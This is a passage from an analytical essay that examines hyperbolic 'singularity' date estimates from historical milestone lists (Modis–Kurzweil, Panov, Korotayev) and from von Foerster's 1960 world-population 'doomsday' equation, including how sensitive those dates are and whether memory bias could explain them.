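| | 1950–1995 | 45 | 2042 |
| Panov (C = 1.886) | 1500–1835 | 335 | 2132 |
| | 1835–1950 | 115 | 2052 |
| | 1950–1991 | 41 | 2027 |

The four Modis–Kurzweil dates span more than a century. The fitted date of 2029 is mainly a compromise between 2003 and 2042. Moving the 1950 milestone to 1960 would change those two dates to 2023 and 2032.

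Older intervals give absurd dates. The 220 million years from the Cambrian explosion to the first mammals imply a singularity 22 million years from now. The next interval, from the first mammals to the first flowering plants, implies a singularity 64 million years ago. The curve fits the Cambrian interval well, since the interval is only 5 percent longer than predicted, but 5 percent of an interval that long is millions of years.

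The final interval in Panov's series gives exactly the fitted date of 2027, but this match depends on the value of C. With C refitted to about 1.67 for a simple hyperbola, the three intervals imply 2059, 2027 and 2018, so 2027 comes instead from the interval between the steam revolution and 1950.

### Without the events of the 1990s

Panov's last interval depends on his counting the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991 as a milestone. Moving that closing event by one year shifts the date implied by the interval by almost two years. If he had chosen the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989 instead, the implied date would be 2024. Modis's closing year of 1995 would give 2035, and a historian who saw no turning point between 1950 and 2010 would get 2063.

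Repeating the full regression on the published dates gives 2031 for the Modis–Kurzweil series and 2028 for Panov's, within two years of Korotayev's results. But leaving out the final events, from the 1990s, changes the best-fitting dates to about 2005 for the Modis–Kurzweil series and about 2058 for Panov's.

When the last event is dropped from each list, the two dates move in opposite directions because Modis's last remaining gap is the short one from 1900 to 1950, which implies an early singularity, while Panov's is the long one from 1835 to 1950, which implies a late one. The dates are about two years apart with those events included and about 53 years apart without them.

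### A straight line through the gaps

A group of physicists in Italy refitted both lists by another method. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, report a singularity date of 2058 ± 18 for Modis's list and 2016 ± 3 for Panov's. They work with the gaps themselves, which on a hyperbola shrink along a straight line and reach zero at the singularity date. Their line has the form

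gap = g + b × (years before the last plotted milestone)

where g is the last observed gap and b is the slope. They force the line through that last gap, so that only the slope remains to be fitted, and then extend the line forwards until it reaches zero. This happens g/b years after the last plotted milestone.

For Modis's list, g is 45 years and the fitted slope is 0.513, so the line reaches zero after 88 years. For Panov's list, g is 40 years, because 1991 is rounded to 30 years before 2020. The slope is 0.608, so the line reaches zero 66 years after 1950. The slope is one divided by C, so this repeats the table's single-interval calculation for the last interval, with a slightly different C. The older milestones affect the date only through the slope.

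In an ordinary straight-line fit, a few of the oldest intervals determine the slope almost completely, because errors count in years. Ten percent of the gap between the Milky Way and the origin of life is 600 million years, while 10 percent of the gap between the Industrial Revolution and modern physics is 12.5 years. In Korotayev's log-log fit, a gap that is 10 percent too long counts the same wherever it falls in the list.

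Leaving out one milestone, the origin of the Milky Way, moves the date from Modis's series by 12 years. A plain least-squares line through his published gaps, anchored on the last one, has a slope of about 0.58 and reaches zero in 2027. Without the Milky Way, the slope falls to 0.50 and the date moves to 2039. It is hard to see why the galaxy's formation should affect a twenty-first-century date this much. The reported slope of 0.513 lies between these two slopes, so Bellina and colleagues may have weighted the points in some further way.

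Their date for Modis's list also rests on a mistake. The appendix describes Modis's ages as years before 2020, but Modis counts back from 2000. The fit therefore places the transistor and nuclear energy in 1970 instead of 1950, and the internet in 2015 instead of 1995. Counting the 88 years from 1950 gives 2038 instead of 2058. The date for Panov's list doesn't need this correction, because most of his recent milestones have calendar dates and the appendix converts them correctly.

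With this correction, the two dates are 2038 ± 18 and 2016 ± 3. Korotayev's 2029 is well within the first range, but his 2027 is far outside the second. The stated error of three years is probably much too small, since moving the closing event of Panov's list by four years would move the date by almost seven. The errors given for the slopes would account for only about one year of the ±18 and a fraction of a year of the ±3.

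Bellina and colleagues also doubt these dates, writing that the result depends strongly on where the data end and that a reliable estimate is "almost impossible". They argue that the singularity results from treating separate events as a continuous flow. To show this, they move forward one milestone at a time, keeping the pace constant during each gap and raising it at the next milestone. The first new milestone comes 30 years after the internet and the second 20 years later. They date these to 2045 and 2065, which should be 2025 and 2045 after the same correction. Because the second milestone falls after the singularity date, they conclude that the step-by-step model has no singularity.

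This calculation does not support that conclusion. Each gap is the previous one divided by about 1.51, so the gaps have a finite sum of about 133 years (45 + 30 + 20 + 13 + …). Counting from 1950, infinitely many milestones would still occur before about 2083. The calculation therefore moves the singularity date by 45 years but does not remove it. The singularity would disappear if the model advanced by a fixed step, such as one year, because the rate would then be finite after any number of steps.

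### Panov's date of 2004

Panov fitted his own list before Korotayev did and got a much earlier date. In *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, Panov (2005) plotted the time remaining until the singularity, on a logarithmic scale, against the milestone number. The points fall on a straight line if the acceleration coefficient α is constant. The best fit gave α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and a singularity date of t* = 2004 ± 15.

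This method uses each milestone's position in the list instead of the gap that follows it. The last milestone therefore counts even if nothing comes after it, so Panov could end his English list in 1950. But adding or removing a milestone changes the position of every later one, so the result depends on how evenly the compiler has divided history throughout the list.

In Korotayev's 2017 slides, Panov's formula puts the singularity at 2004 when the series starts with the origin of life, but at 2064 when it starts with the Middle Palaeolithic, the period of the Neanderthals. With 2064 as the end date, each of the eight steps from the Neanderthals to 1950 divides the remaining time by about 2.4 on average. The intervals shrink by a slightly smaller factor in the human part of the list than in the whole list, which is enough to move the date by 60 years.

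Panov writes that his analysis does not need high accuracy and that each milestone date could safely move by up to 30 percent of its distance from the present. That margin is reasonable for the overall straight line, which covers eight powers of ten, but not for the singularity date. In 2005, 30 percent of the distance to 1950 was about 16 years. Moving the 1950 milestone by up to that much in either direction, while keeping the 1991 milestone and Korotayev's value of C, shifts the singularity date implied by the last interval from 2027 to between 2013 and 2042.

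Korotayev objects that hardly anyone had extended the hyperbola to a singularity date, although some writers have described the calculations as unanimous. He quotes Akop Nazaretyan, a Russian scholar of Big History, who wrote that researchers had done so and agreed almost completely on the middle of the twenty-first century. Neither Kurzweil nor the economist Graeme Snooks, whom Nazaretyan names, had calculated a singularity date, and Panov's result was 2004.

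### Dates from other series

Korotayev later applied his method to a list of changes in technology. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, 2022), which expands a 2020 paper, divides the last 40,000 years into four systems of production: hunting and gathering, farming and crafts, trade and industry, and a "scientific-cybernetic" system that began in 1955. Each system has six phases, and the start of each phase counts as a milestone.

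The phases observed so far give 19 rates, from the Upper Palaeolithic to the phase of 1955–1995. The best-fitting singularity date is 2018, with an exponent of 0.9 and an R² of 0.98. The exponent is rounded to 1, as in the earlier article, but here the rounding makes the rate at the start of the series too low by a factor of almost three.

Grinin and colleagues do not treat 2018 as their main result. They believe that technology slows down and speeds up in cycles, and that the phases of each system keep roughly the same proportions. They therefore forecast that the phases of the present system will shorten from 35 years to 10 by 2080. Adding four forecast rates to the 19 observed ones moves the singularity date to 2106. The exponent becomes 0.98, and R² remains 0.98.

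The forecast rates are assumptions, so 2106 is not independent evidence about when anything will happen. The comparison still shows that R² is a poor guide to the date, since two curves whose dates are 88 years apart fit their data equally well. The date of 2018 also gives Korotayev's earlier dates little independent support. As Grinin and colleagues point out, seven of Panov's eight milestones from the Upper Palaeolithic onwards explicitly involve major advances in technology, so the two lists largely describe the same events.

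World economic output provides another series, one that does not depend on anyone's choice of milestones. For much of history, it followed a steeper curve, C/(t* − t)². Korotayev and his colleagues had fitted this curve to the economist Angus Maddison's estimates and found a singularity in 2005. According to Korotayev, Rein Taagepera had found the same date in 1976 using the estimates then available. Korotayev remarks that this date is very close to Panov's 2004.

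Bellina and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to estimates from 700 to 2018 and report 2048 ± 0.4. This is another small slip in the base year, since their calculation puts the singularity 27.7 years after 2018, which is 2046. That is 41 years later than 2005, partly because a curve that passes through the finite output figure for 2018 must become infinite after 2018. The economy had also stopped following the old hyperbola, in 1973 by Korotayev's dating, and slower growth in the newer data pushes the fitted date later. The error of 0.4 years covers only the scatter around the chosen curve, not the uncertainty about whether the economy still follows it.

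Korotayev also mentions two older calculations based on turning points. The Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko published one in 2001, which used a somewhat different method and gave a date of 1981. The American historian Henry Adams made the other in 1909, and Korotayev believes it was the earliest attempt. One version of Adams's calculation gave 1921 and another gave 2025. Korotayev notes that 2025 is close to his own result for Panov's list, but 1921 is more than a century before that result.

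### The margin of error and the two-year match

Korotayev gives no error range for either singularity date. Applying the standard least-squares formula to his regression gives a standard error of about 17 years for both lists, close to the 15 years Panov found by his own method. The 95 percent range runs from about 2000 to the mid-2070s in each case. If the hyperbola is the right curve, the lists fit 2029 much better than 1970 or 2150, but not clearly better than 2015 or 2050.

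Even these ranges are probably too narrow. They account for the scatter of the points around the curve, but not for doubt about which events belong in the list or whether the curve will continue to hold. The formula also treats the rates as independent, although moving one milestone lengthens the gap on one side and shortens the other.

The dates 2027 and 2029 are much closer together than one would expect from errors this large. If two independent estimates each have a standard error of 17 years, their difference has a standard error of about 24 years. Even if both lists followed a hyperbola with exactly the same singularity date, the fitted dates would differ by 16 years or more about half the time, and by two years or less only about once in 15 attempts. The close match is therefore mostly luck, and dates 15 or 20 years apart would have supported a common law of acceleration about as well.

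The two estimates are also not fully independent, because the rate for 1950, which affects the date most, is nearly the same in both lists. Korotayev's footnote about coincidence describes the closeness of the dates better than his main text, which calls it "really impressive".

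## Whether the way the lists were made produces the curve

Both lists follow a hyperbola closely, whatever its exact end date. The pace of change may really have risen this way, or people may remember and record recent events in finer detail than old ones. In the second case, a list of "major events" would thin out with age even if the true pace had been constant. Eight of the 27 milestones in the Modis–Kurzweil series fall within the last 5,000 years of a 10-billion-year span, which a sceptic could attribute to historians knowing that period best.

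The lists thin out further back partly because there is less evidence of earlier events. Erosion and heat have destroyed most of the oldest rocks, soft-bodied organisms seldom leave fossils, and writing is only about 5,000 years old. The rest of the thinning would come from the people who compile the lists.

### The Weber–Fechner law

Korotayev discusses this objection in terms of the Weber–Fechner law from nineteenth-century psychology. Ernst Weber found that the smallest difference people can notice between two stimuli is proportional to their size. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 grams will need about 1,020 grams to notice a difference from 1,000. Gustav Fechner concluded that the felt strength of a stimulus grows with the logarithm of its physical strength. If the law also applies to how people perceive the past, 10 and 20 years ago feel as far apart as 10 million and 20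 million years ago.

A hyperbola follows in one step. Let a be the age of an event and p its felt distance from the present, so that

p = m ln a

where m is a constant. Suppose a compiler spaces milestones evenly in felt distance, one for each unit of p. The number of milestones per year of real time is then

dp/da = m/a

This is a hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 1, and it becomes infinite at a = 0, the compiler's own present.

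The objection therefore explains the exponents close to 1, the result that impressed Korotayev most. It also weakens his argument from the independence of the two lists. Modis and Panov read different books, but if both perceived the past logarithmically, they would have produced the same kind of curve from any books. They also published their lists about a year apart, so the bias would give them nearly the same singularity date.

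### Schmidhuber's and Kelly's versions

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber raised the same doubt about his own list, published in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006). He starts from an end date of 2040 and counts back in 80-year human lifetimes, doubling the number each time. Modern humans spread out from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, the bow and arrow appears at 256, agriculture at 128 and writing at 64. Later entries include ancient Greece (32 lifetimes), the early industrial revolution (4), the first commercial computers (1) and the World Wide Web (one half). He gives each date a margin of "not much more than 10 percent".

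On this list, half of the remaining time passes between each milestone and the next, so the rate is exactly 2 divided by the time remaining. That is almost the same as Korotayev's equation for the Modis–Kurzweil series, with 2040 in place of 2029. But Schmidhuber got it by setting a grid of dates first and then finding events to match, and there is usually an event that fits. His entry at 8 lifetimes before 2040, or about 1400, includes the Mongol Empire, gunpowder, the Renaissance, European printing and the Reformation. Elsewhere in the paper he puts the Reformation at about 1516, which is 18 percent closer to 2040 than the grid date.

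Schmidhuber himself warns that he has a motive to notice patterns that fit a convergence and ignore others, because he was born in 1963, would like to witness the convergence and does not expect to live long past 2040. He adds that the historians Kurzweil relied on are all contemporary and may share a similar bias. He suggests that a historian in 1525 could have started with printing in about 1444, added the rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and predicted that history would converge around 1540.

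His explanation is that individuals and societies may give equal amounts of memory to periods that double in length the further back they go. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would get about as much memory as those from one to two lifetimes ago. This again gives the Weber–Fechner hyperbola. He also mentions a second rule, in which everything older than n years shares an amount of memory proportional to 1/n. If the number of remembered events older than n falls as 1/n, the number per year falls as 1/n², so the exponent would be 2. The exponents Korotayev found rule out this second rule for both lists, but not the first.

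Kevin Kelly's objection is more about the graph than about memory. In his Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he points out that Kurzweil's log-log chart stops about 30 years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, the singularity appeared to be happening already. Kelly argues that Benjamin Franklin would have got the same result in 1800, and that a chart drawn in 3006 will still show a singularity approaching.

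Korotayev estimates the end date instead of counting back from the present, so his method can be tried on Kelly's example. Fitting a simple hyperbola to only the Modis–Kurzweil milestones that had happened by 1800 gives a singularity date of about 2080, not 1800, with a standard error of roughly 110 years. However, Modis chose these milestones around 2000, and Franklin would have made a different list. Any bias in Modis's choices is centred on 2000, and a result of 2080 ± 110 is compatible with that too. A fair test of Kelly's claim needs a list drawn up in 1800.

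### A list of random dates

A null model, a deliberately simple process used as a baseline, shows how much of the fit needs explaining. This one has 27 events. The first and last are dated as in the Modis–Kurzweil series, and the other 25 are placed uniformly at random on a logarithmic scale of the time remaining until 2029. Each tenfold range of time then gets about the same number of events, as the Weber–Fechner law would suggest.

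Let x be the time remaining at one event, and let f be the factor by which it has shrunk by the next. The gap between the two events is x − x/f, so the rate is

y = (1/x) × f/(f − 1)

and in logarithms

log y = −log x + log(f/(f − 1))

The factor f comes from the random scatter and does not depend on age, so the last term only adds noise and the expected slope is −1. Both axes of the plot use the same dates. x is the time from a milestone to the end date, and y is one divided by a gap that lies within that time. The gap can't be longer than the time remaining, so no point can lie below the line y = 1/x. Korotayev's fitted curve, at about 2/x, is only a factor of two above that line.

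The expected R² follows from the size of the noise. The logarithm of x covers a range of about 19.5 in natural-log units, which gives it a variance of 19.5²/12, or about 31.7. For 27 events over this range, the noise term has a variance of about 1.1. The share of the variation that the line accounts for is therefore roughly

R² ≈ 31.7/(31.7 + 1.1) ≈ 0.97

Individual random lists would typically score between about 0.95 and 0.98, with exponents within about 0.04 of 1. A steady exponential would also fit them very badly, so its poor fit to the real data does not count against the objection.

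Random dates are enough to produce an R² of 0.97, a value most readers would consider high. But Korotayev's R² is 0.9989, so his hyperbola leaves only 0.11 percent of the variation unexplained, compared with about 3 percent for the random lists.

The difference comes from the spacing of the milestones. The table compares the steps between them, where a step is the factor f by which the remaining time shrinks. The figures for the random lists are expected values.

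| List | Smallest step | Largest step | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 random dates | 1.03 | 18 | about 0.97 |
| 27 random dates, no step smaller than 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.7 | about 0.998 |
| Modis–Kurzweil series | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.9989 |
| Panov series | 1.6 | 5.1 | 0.9991 |

The real lists lack the clusters and long gaps that random dates tend to produce. On a logarithmic scale, the steps between their dates vary by about 30 percent around the average, while random steps would vary by nearly 100 percent. The smallest step in the Modis–Kurzweil series, from the first mammals and dinosaurs to the first flowering plants, is a factor of 1.51. In a random list of the same length, the smallest step would be at least this large only about twice in a billion attempts.

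This rules out the simplest form of the null model, in which compilers pick each date independently of the others. But compilers don't work that way, because they usually treat two events that are close together as one. The second row of the table adds this habit to the random model by forbidding any step smaller than 1.5, which raises the expected R² from 0.97 to about 0.998. Merging neighbouring events can therefore account for most of what looked exceptional about Korotayev's fit.

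Modis reduced 302 dates to 28 clusters. Panov relied mostly on the starts of recognised periods, and scholars rarely date the start of a new geological era or historical age soon after the start of the last one.

Real acceleration could also produce even steps. If each turning point makes the next one come sooner by a fairly constant factor, as Panov's acceleration coefficient implies, the remaining time will shrink in regular steps without the compiler choosing events to fit. The random model is also compatible with real acceleration. If events happen at random but their rate rises as one over the remaining time, they are spread evenly in the logarithm of that time. A hyperbolic history and a steady history remembered on a logarithmic scale therefore produce the same scatter of points. R² can't be used to distinguish them, because it measures only how closely the points follow the line.

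### Korotayev's reply

Korotayev (2020), in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, accepts that the Weber–Fechner effect can produce series with a hyperbolic shape, but concludes that real hyperbolic acceleration mainly explains the shape of the Panov and Modis–Kurzweil series. In *Fresh Look at the Global History*, a review of the volume that contains the chapter, Harper (2020) finds that it "clearly shows that the hyperbolic growth pattern is real". The volume's editors, Korotayev and LePoire, are more cautious in their summary. They mention human perception as a reason to question whether the trends are real, and answer only that the trend helps people to understand long stretches of time.

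The singularity dates weakly support Korotayev's conclusion. If the curve came purely from logarithmic memory, the singularity would fall at the compiler's present, which was about 2000 for Modis and 2003 for Panov. Korotayev's dates are 29 and 24 years later. The standard error is about 17 years, so these differences are 1.7 and 1.4 standard errors. They are also not independent evidence, because both depend heavily on the 1950 milestone.

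The bias could also lead to a later date. Weber's rule breaks down for very weak stimuli, and psychologists often correct it by adding a constant. For the past, this would mean that people's sense of distance depends on a + a₀ instead of a alone, where a₀ is a fixed number of years. The number of milestones per year becomes

m/(a + a₀)

which is infinite a₀ years after the compiler's present. A value of 24 to 29 years would give both of Korotayev's dates. It would mean that events within about a generation of the present all seem similarly recent, so that a compiler does not split them finely. The Technium offers a possible reason, since Kelly holds that people living through a great transition cannot perceive it until it is over. This version of the bias has one more adjustable constant than the simple one, but so does a real hyperbola, whose end date is also free.

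A better test would compare lists made at different times. If the curve reflects a real law, the singularity date should stay roughly the same whenever the list was made, but if it arises because compilers remember recent events better, later lists should give later dates. Henry Adams's 1909 calculations are the only early example in this debate, and they gave mixed results. One gave 1921, only 12 years later, which fits the memory explanation, and the other gave 2025, which is close to the modern dates.

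Korotayev's case is stronger when one considers what a constant pace would imply. The last Modis–Kurzweil rate is one milestone per 45 years. At that pace, the 4 billion years since life began would have contained about 90 million turning points on the scale of the transistor, nearly all of which left no known trace, and that is very hard to believe. Life consisted of single cells for most of that time, and Panov writes in his entry on the origin of life, as Korotayev reproduces it, that the first 2 to 2.5 billion years passed "without any great shocks". Missing fossils may hide many events, but probably not tens of millions comparable to the rise of computing.

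So some of the acceleration is almost certainly real, but this does not establish that the real acceleration is hyperbolic. The rate of events in a list is the true rate multiplied by the share of events that compilers include, so the two exponents add. If the true rate and the share each rose with an exponent of 0.5, the list would show an exponent of 1. The true rate would then have risen about ten-thousandfold from the formation of the Milky Way to 1950, instead of more than a hundred-million-fold. The lists fix only the sum of the two exponents, so they cannot establish Korotayev's conclusion that real acceleration accounts for most of the acceleration in the lists.

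Kurzweil used his graphs only to show that change had accelerated. The argument from 90 million missing turning points supports that conclusion, though the straight line on the graph adds little to it. Modis accepts that his milestones ignore how complexity developed elsewhere in the universe, and writes that "the human point of view is all that counts!" That position is coherent for describing how people experience change, but by taking it he gives up the claim that the milestones measure a process independent of the observer.

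### Evidence that could settle the matter

The most direct remedy is to choose milestones by a rule fixed before anyone knows what curve they will form. The five largest mass extinctions show how much this can matter. Palaeontologists identify them by the share of species or larger groups that disappeared, and date them to about 445, 372, 252, 201 and 66 million years ago. The gaps between them are 73, 120, 51 and 135 million years, so they do not shrink over time, and the last is the longest. On Korotayev's curve for the Modis–Kurzweil series, the gaps shrink from about 217 million years after the first of these dates to about 98 million after the fourth. Panov's list includes the extinctions that mark the start of the Mesozoic and the Cenozoic but has no separate entries for the other three.

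This shows that great biological upheavals need not become more frequent over time, and that Panov's selection affects the shape of this part of his curve. It does not refute a hyperbola, because extinctions don't measure complexity. A fuller test would need a rule that applied to both biology and human history, such as a minimum rise in the energy that living things or societies use, and people who did not know the study's purpose would have to apply it. Nobody has yet agreed on such a rule, and it may be hard to find one that treats the first cells and the internet in the same way.

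Future milestones raise the same problem. Modis calculated that if his milestones followed an exponential trend, new ones should have appeared in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and he found in 2022 that none had. This is slight evidence against a simple bias towards recent events, which would tempt a compiler to add something from the last twenty years. However, Modis had forecast that his next milestone would not come until about 2033, so he was not a neutral judge. Someone who expected acceleration could have counted the smartphone or deep learning. Two people could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same two decades unless they had agreed beforehand on what would count.

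Measured quantities avoid most of this difficulty. Estimating world population, energy use or the number of animal genera in the fossil record does not require anyone to judge which items are important enough to count. These series are also biased, since palaeontologists find more genera in younger rocks partly because more of those rocks survive, and population estimates for periods before modern censuses are reconstructions. But researchers can study and partly correct such errors, for example by measuring how much rock of each age remains. A measured series that followed a hyperbola would be better evidence of real acceleration than a third list of milestones, though only for the quantity measured and the period it covers.

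## The world-population curve and its date of November 2026

World population is the oldest of the three series that Korotayev compared, and the only one made up of measurements or estimates of a quantity. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, fitted a hyperbola to it in their *Science* paper "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Newspapers and magazines around the world discussed the paper, according to MacEachern (2026) in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*.

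### The 1960 equation

Von Foerster and his colleagues began with the simplest law of population growth:

dN/dt = aN

Here N is the number of individuals and a is the growth per individual, or births minus deaths. If a is constant, growth is exponential. Crowded organisms compete for food, so biologists who study fruit flies in bottles or bacteria in dishes usually let a fall as N rises, which gives the logistic curve.

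The three argued that people might differ from fruit flies because they communicate. People can form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may protect and feed its members better, so a could rise with N. They tried the form

a = a₀N^(1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants. If k is 1, total growth is proportional to N², as on a hyperbola.

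To test the idea, they searched almanacs, encyclopaedias and official statistics for estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They left out any that seemed to repeat another source and kept 24. The least-squares fit was

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates differ from the curve by about 7 percent on average. The exponent is close to 1, with a stated error of ±0.009. The date has an error of ±5.5 years, so the curve could become infinite at any time from mid-2021 to mid-2032. The dates from the milestone lists are much less precise, with standard errors of about 17 years.

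The exact day, Friday 13 November, was a joke. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, explains in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026) that it was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted value of 2026.87 has only two decimal places, so it covers about four days in mid-November, and von Foerster could choose his birthday from among them.

### What the 1960 paper predicted

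The date von Foerster and colleagues gave depended on population continuing to grow as it had for two thousand years. Pessimists at the time feared famine, but von Foerster and colleagues argued that technology had kept up with population for more than 100 generations and would do so for at least three more. They predicted that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

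They wanted people to prevent this with a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. It would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. Among existing proposals, they mentioned laws and heavy taxes on larger families. They also mentioned space travel, but regretted that the travellers could not be allowed back.

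Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, confirms that von Foerster did not expect a doomsday in 2026. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026), he writes that von Foerster wanted to show that past trends are a poor guide to self-regulating systems, and to persuade people to act before finite resources forced them to. Rocha was replying to Javier Birchenall's retrospective in *Science*, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026). He credits Birchenall with describing the equation's originality, early success and eventual failure, but thinks Birchenall missed the humour.

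Korotayev writes that the real implication of the 1960 paper was that the old pattern of growth was about to end. That is a reasonable conclusion from the equation, since population cannot become infinite. But the paper describes what would happen without a slowdown and argues for bringing one about, rather than forecasting one.

### Checking the curve by hand

Korotayev rounds the exponent to 1 and the date to 2027, and uses a new constant:

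N = 215,000/(2027 − t)

N is now in millions. For 1960 this gives 215,000/67, or 3,209 million people, which is 7 percent above the actual number of about 3 billion. In the original equation, 66.87 years remain, and 66.87^0.99 is about 64.1. This gives 179 billion/64.1, or 2.79 billion people, which is 7 percent too low.

The table shows the same calculation for other years. The actual figures for 1650 and 1850 come from Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997), the one for 2000 from an article by Robert Wyman, and the one for 2020 from Bellina and colleagues. The rest come from a booklet by Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021).

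| Year | Actual population, billions | 1960 equation | Korotayev's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 1850 | 1.13 | 1.07 | 1.21 |
| 1930 | 2 | 1.93 | 2.22 |
| 1960 | 3 | 2.79 | 3.21 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.52 | 4.06 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.66 | 5.38 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 6.89 | 7.96 |
| 2011 | 7 | 11.6 | 13.4 |
| 2020 | 7.79 | 26.6 | 30.7 |

Both versions of the curve fit world population well up to 1974, though Korotayev's is usually somewhat too high and the original somewhat too low. Demographers of the 1940s did much worse with conventional methods. Wyman notes that world population grew three and a half times as fast up to 2000 as they had projected.

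Korotayev reports an R² of 0.996 for the years 1000 to 1970, using historical estimates by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones up to 1950 and United Nations figures after that. He describes the result as a correlation, which measures how closely two series rise and fall together. A curve that was 10 percent too high in every year would still have a perfect correlation, so the errors in the table are compatible with his R².

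The fit is worse in the first millennium. Both equations give only about 100 million people in the year 1, while most modern estimates are between 170 and 300 million. Population must therefore have grown more slowly over the next thousand years than the hyperbola implies. It also fell in the fourteenth century, during the Black Death, and a hyperbola cannot fall before its singularity date. These errors hardly affect R², because the populations were small compared with those of the twentieth century.

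### More people, more inventions

The 1960 paper does not explain in any detail how a larger coalition helps its members. The usual explanation now is technological. The economist Michael Kremer set it out in 1993, and Korotayev and his co-authors have built several models on it.

The argument has two steps. First, for most of history, better technology allowed more people to live, and population soon grew to the new limit, so population was roughly proportional to the level of technology. Second, more people make more inventions. Korotayev quotes Kremer's explanation that a larger population contains more people "lucky or smart enough to come up with new ideas". An invention takes the same work to make however many people use it, so one person's plough design can help feed millions.

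If each person has the same small chance of improving technology, the percentage growth of technology is proportional to N. Population keeps pace with technology, so its percentage growth is also proportional to N:

(1/N) dN/dt = N/C

Multiplying both sides by N gives dN/dt = N²/C, whose solution is the hyperbola. In Korotayev's version, C is 215 billion person-years. A population of 1 billion would then grow by about 0.5 percent a year, and one of 4 billion by about 1.9 percent.

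The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza put more weight on the exchange of information among people than on technology itself. Bellina and colleagues offer a third explanation, that growth depends on the number of possible pairs of people, because reproduction takes two. The number of pairs rises as N², but this is a weak explanation of births. A person in a world of 8 billion has twice as many potential partners as a person in a world of 4 billion, but does not therefore have twice as many children.

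All three explanations lead to the same equation, so the good fit cannot show which is right. Kremer's is the most plausible because it explains why a larger population could grow faster. But it treats invention as spread evenly over humanity, when many important inventions came from a few places at particular times, such as Song China and England during the Industrial Revolution. It may still hold as a long-run average if the inventions eventually spread.

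### How population left the curve

World population reached 2 billion in 1930, 97 years before 2027. On the hyperbola, it should have doubled to 4 billion in half that time, or about 48 years, but it took 44. The next doubling, to 8 billion, should have taken about 26 years and ended in 2000, but it took 48 years and ended in 2022.

The growth rates show when the change happened. The table compares actual growth with that of a simple hyperbola ending in 2027. The last column gives the singularity date of a hyperbola drawn through the first and last population figures of each period:

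t* = (N₂t₂ − N₁t₁)/(N₂ − N₁)

For 1960 to 1974, this is (4 × 1974 − 3 × 1960)/(4 − 3), or 2016.

| Period | Population, billions | Actual growth per year | Growth on the hyperbola | Implied singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1930 | 1.13 to 2 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 2034 |
| 1930–1960 | 2 to 3 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 2020 |
| 1960–1974 | 3 to 4 | 2.1% | 1.7% | 2016 |
| 1974–1987 | 4 to 5 | 1.7% | 2.2% | 2039 |
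| 1987–2011 | 5 to 7 | 1.4% | 3.9% | 2071 |
| 2011–2026 | 7 to 8.3 | 1.1% | 20% | 2107 |

Until the early 1970s, world population grew about as fast as needed to follow the hyperbola, or faster. After that, actual growth slowed while the growth needed to follow the curve kept rising. This supports Korotayev, who dates the departure from the curve to the early 1970s.

Other writers noticed the change much later. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the follow-ups in *Science*, including "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway between the paper and its doomsday date. MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy only around 1993.

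These later dates are compatible with Korotayev's. By 1974 the actual population was about 14 percent above the 1960 curve, so it could grow more slowly than the curve for another twenty years before falling below it. The slowdown was therefore visible in the growth rate before it showed in a comparison of totals.

Population growth departed from the hyperbola because of the demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, as medicine, sanitation and food supplies improve. Population surges while birth rates stay high, and growth slows only when families begin to have fewer children. Much of the world was in this surge when the 1960 paper appeared, which helps explain why growth overtook the hyperbola just before it fell behind.

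The transition also broke the first step in Kremer's argument. Better technology no longer produced a matching rise in population, because people with higher incomes tended to have fewer children. Technology could keep improving, but the number of potential inventors no longer grew in proportion. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) argues that the predicted singularity never came because this feedback loop between technology and population broke.

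In Gibbs's article, Cohen objects that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation, but the paper's proposed remedy was a family of just over two children. Two-thirds of people now live in countries where fertility is below 2.1 births per woman, roughly the level that keeps a population steady in the long run, according to Nater (2026) in *Experts*, an article for the advocacy group Population Connection. China enforced smaller families by law, but in most countries fertility fell without the heavy taxes on large families that people were proposing in 1960.

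About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026, going by the United Nations figure that DeGeurin (2026) cited a month earlier in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. The 1960 equation reaches that number in 2004 and gives roughly 60 trillion people for the day before its singularity date.

Growth has also fallen below an exponential path. Keyfitz (1977), in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, calculated that population would reach about 15 billion by 2050 if it kept growing at the rate of the time. On that path, it would be nearly 10 billion now. In 1997, the demographer Wolfgang Lutz told Discover that world population, then 5.8 billion, would probably never double again. Population is still rising, however, and standard projections do not show a dramatic fall, according to The Conversation's *What pronatalists get wrong about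 population data*.

### How the date shifts with the data

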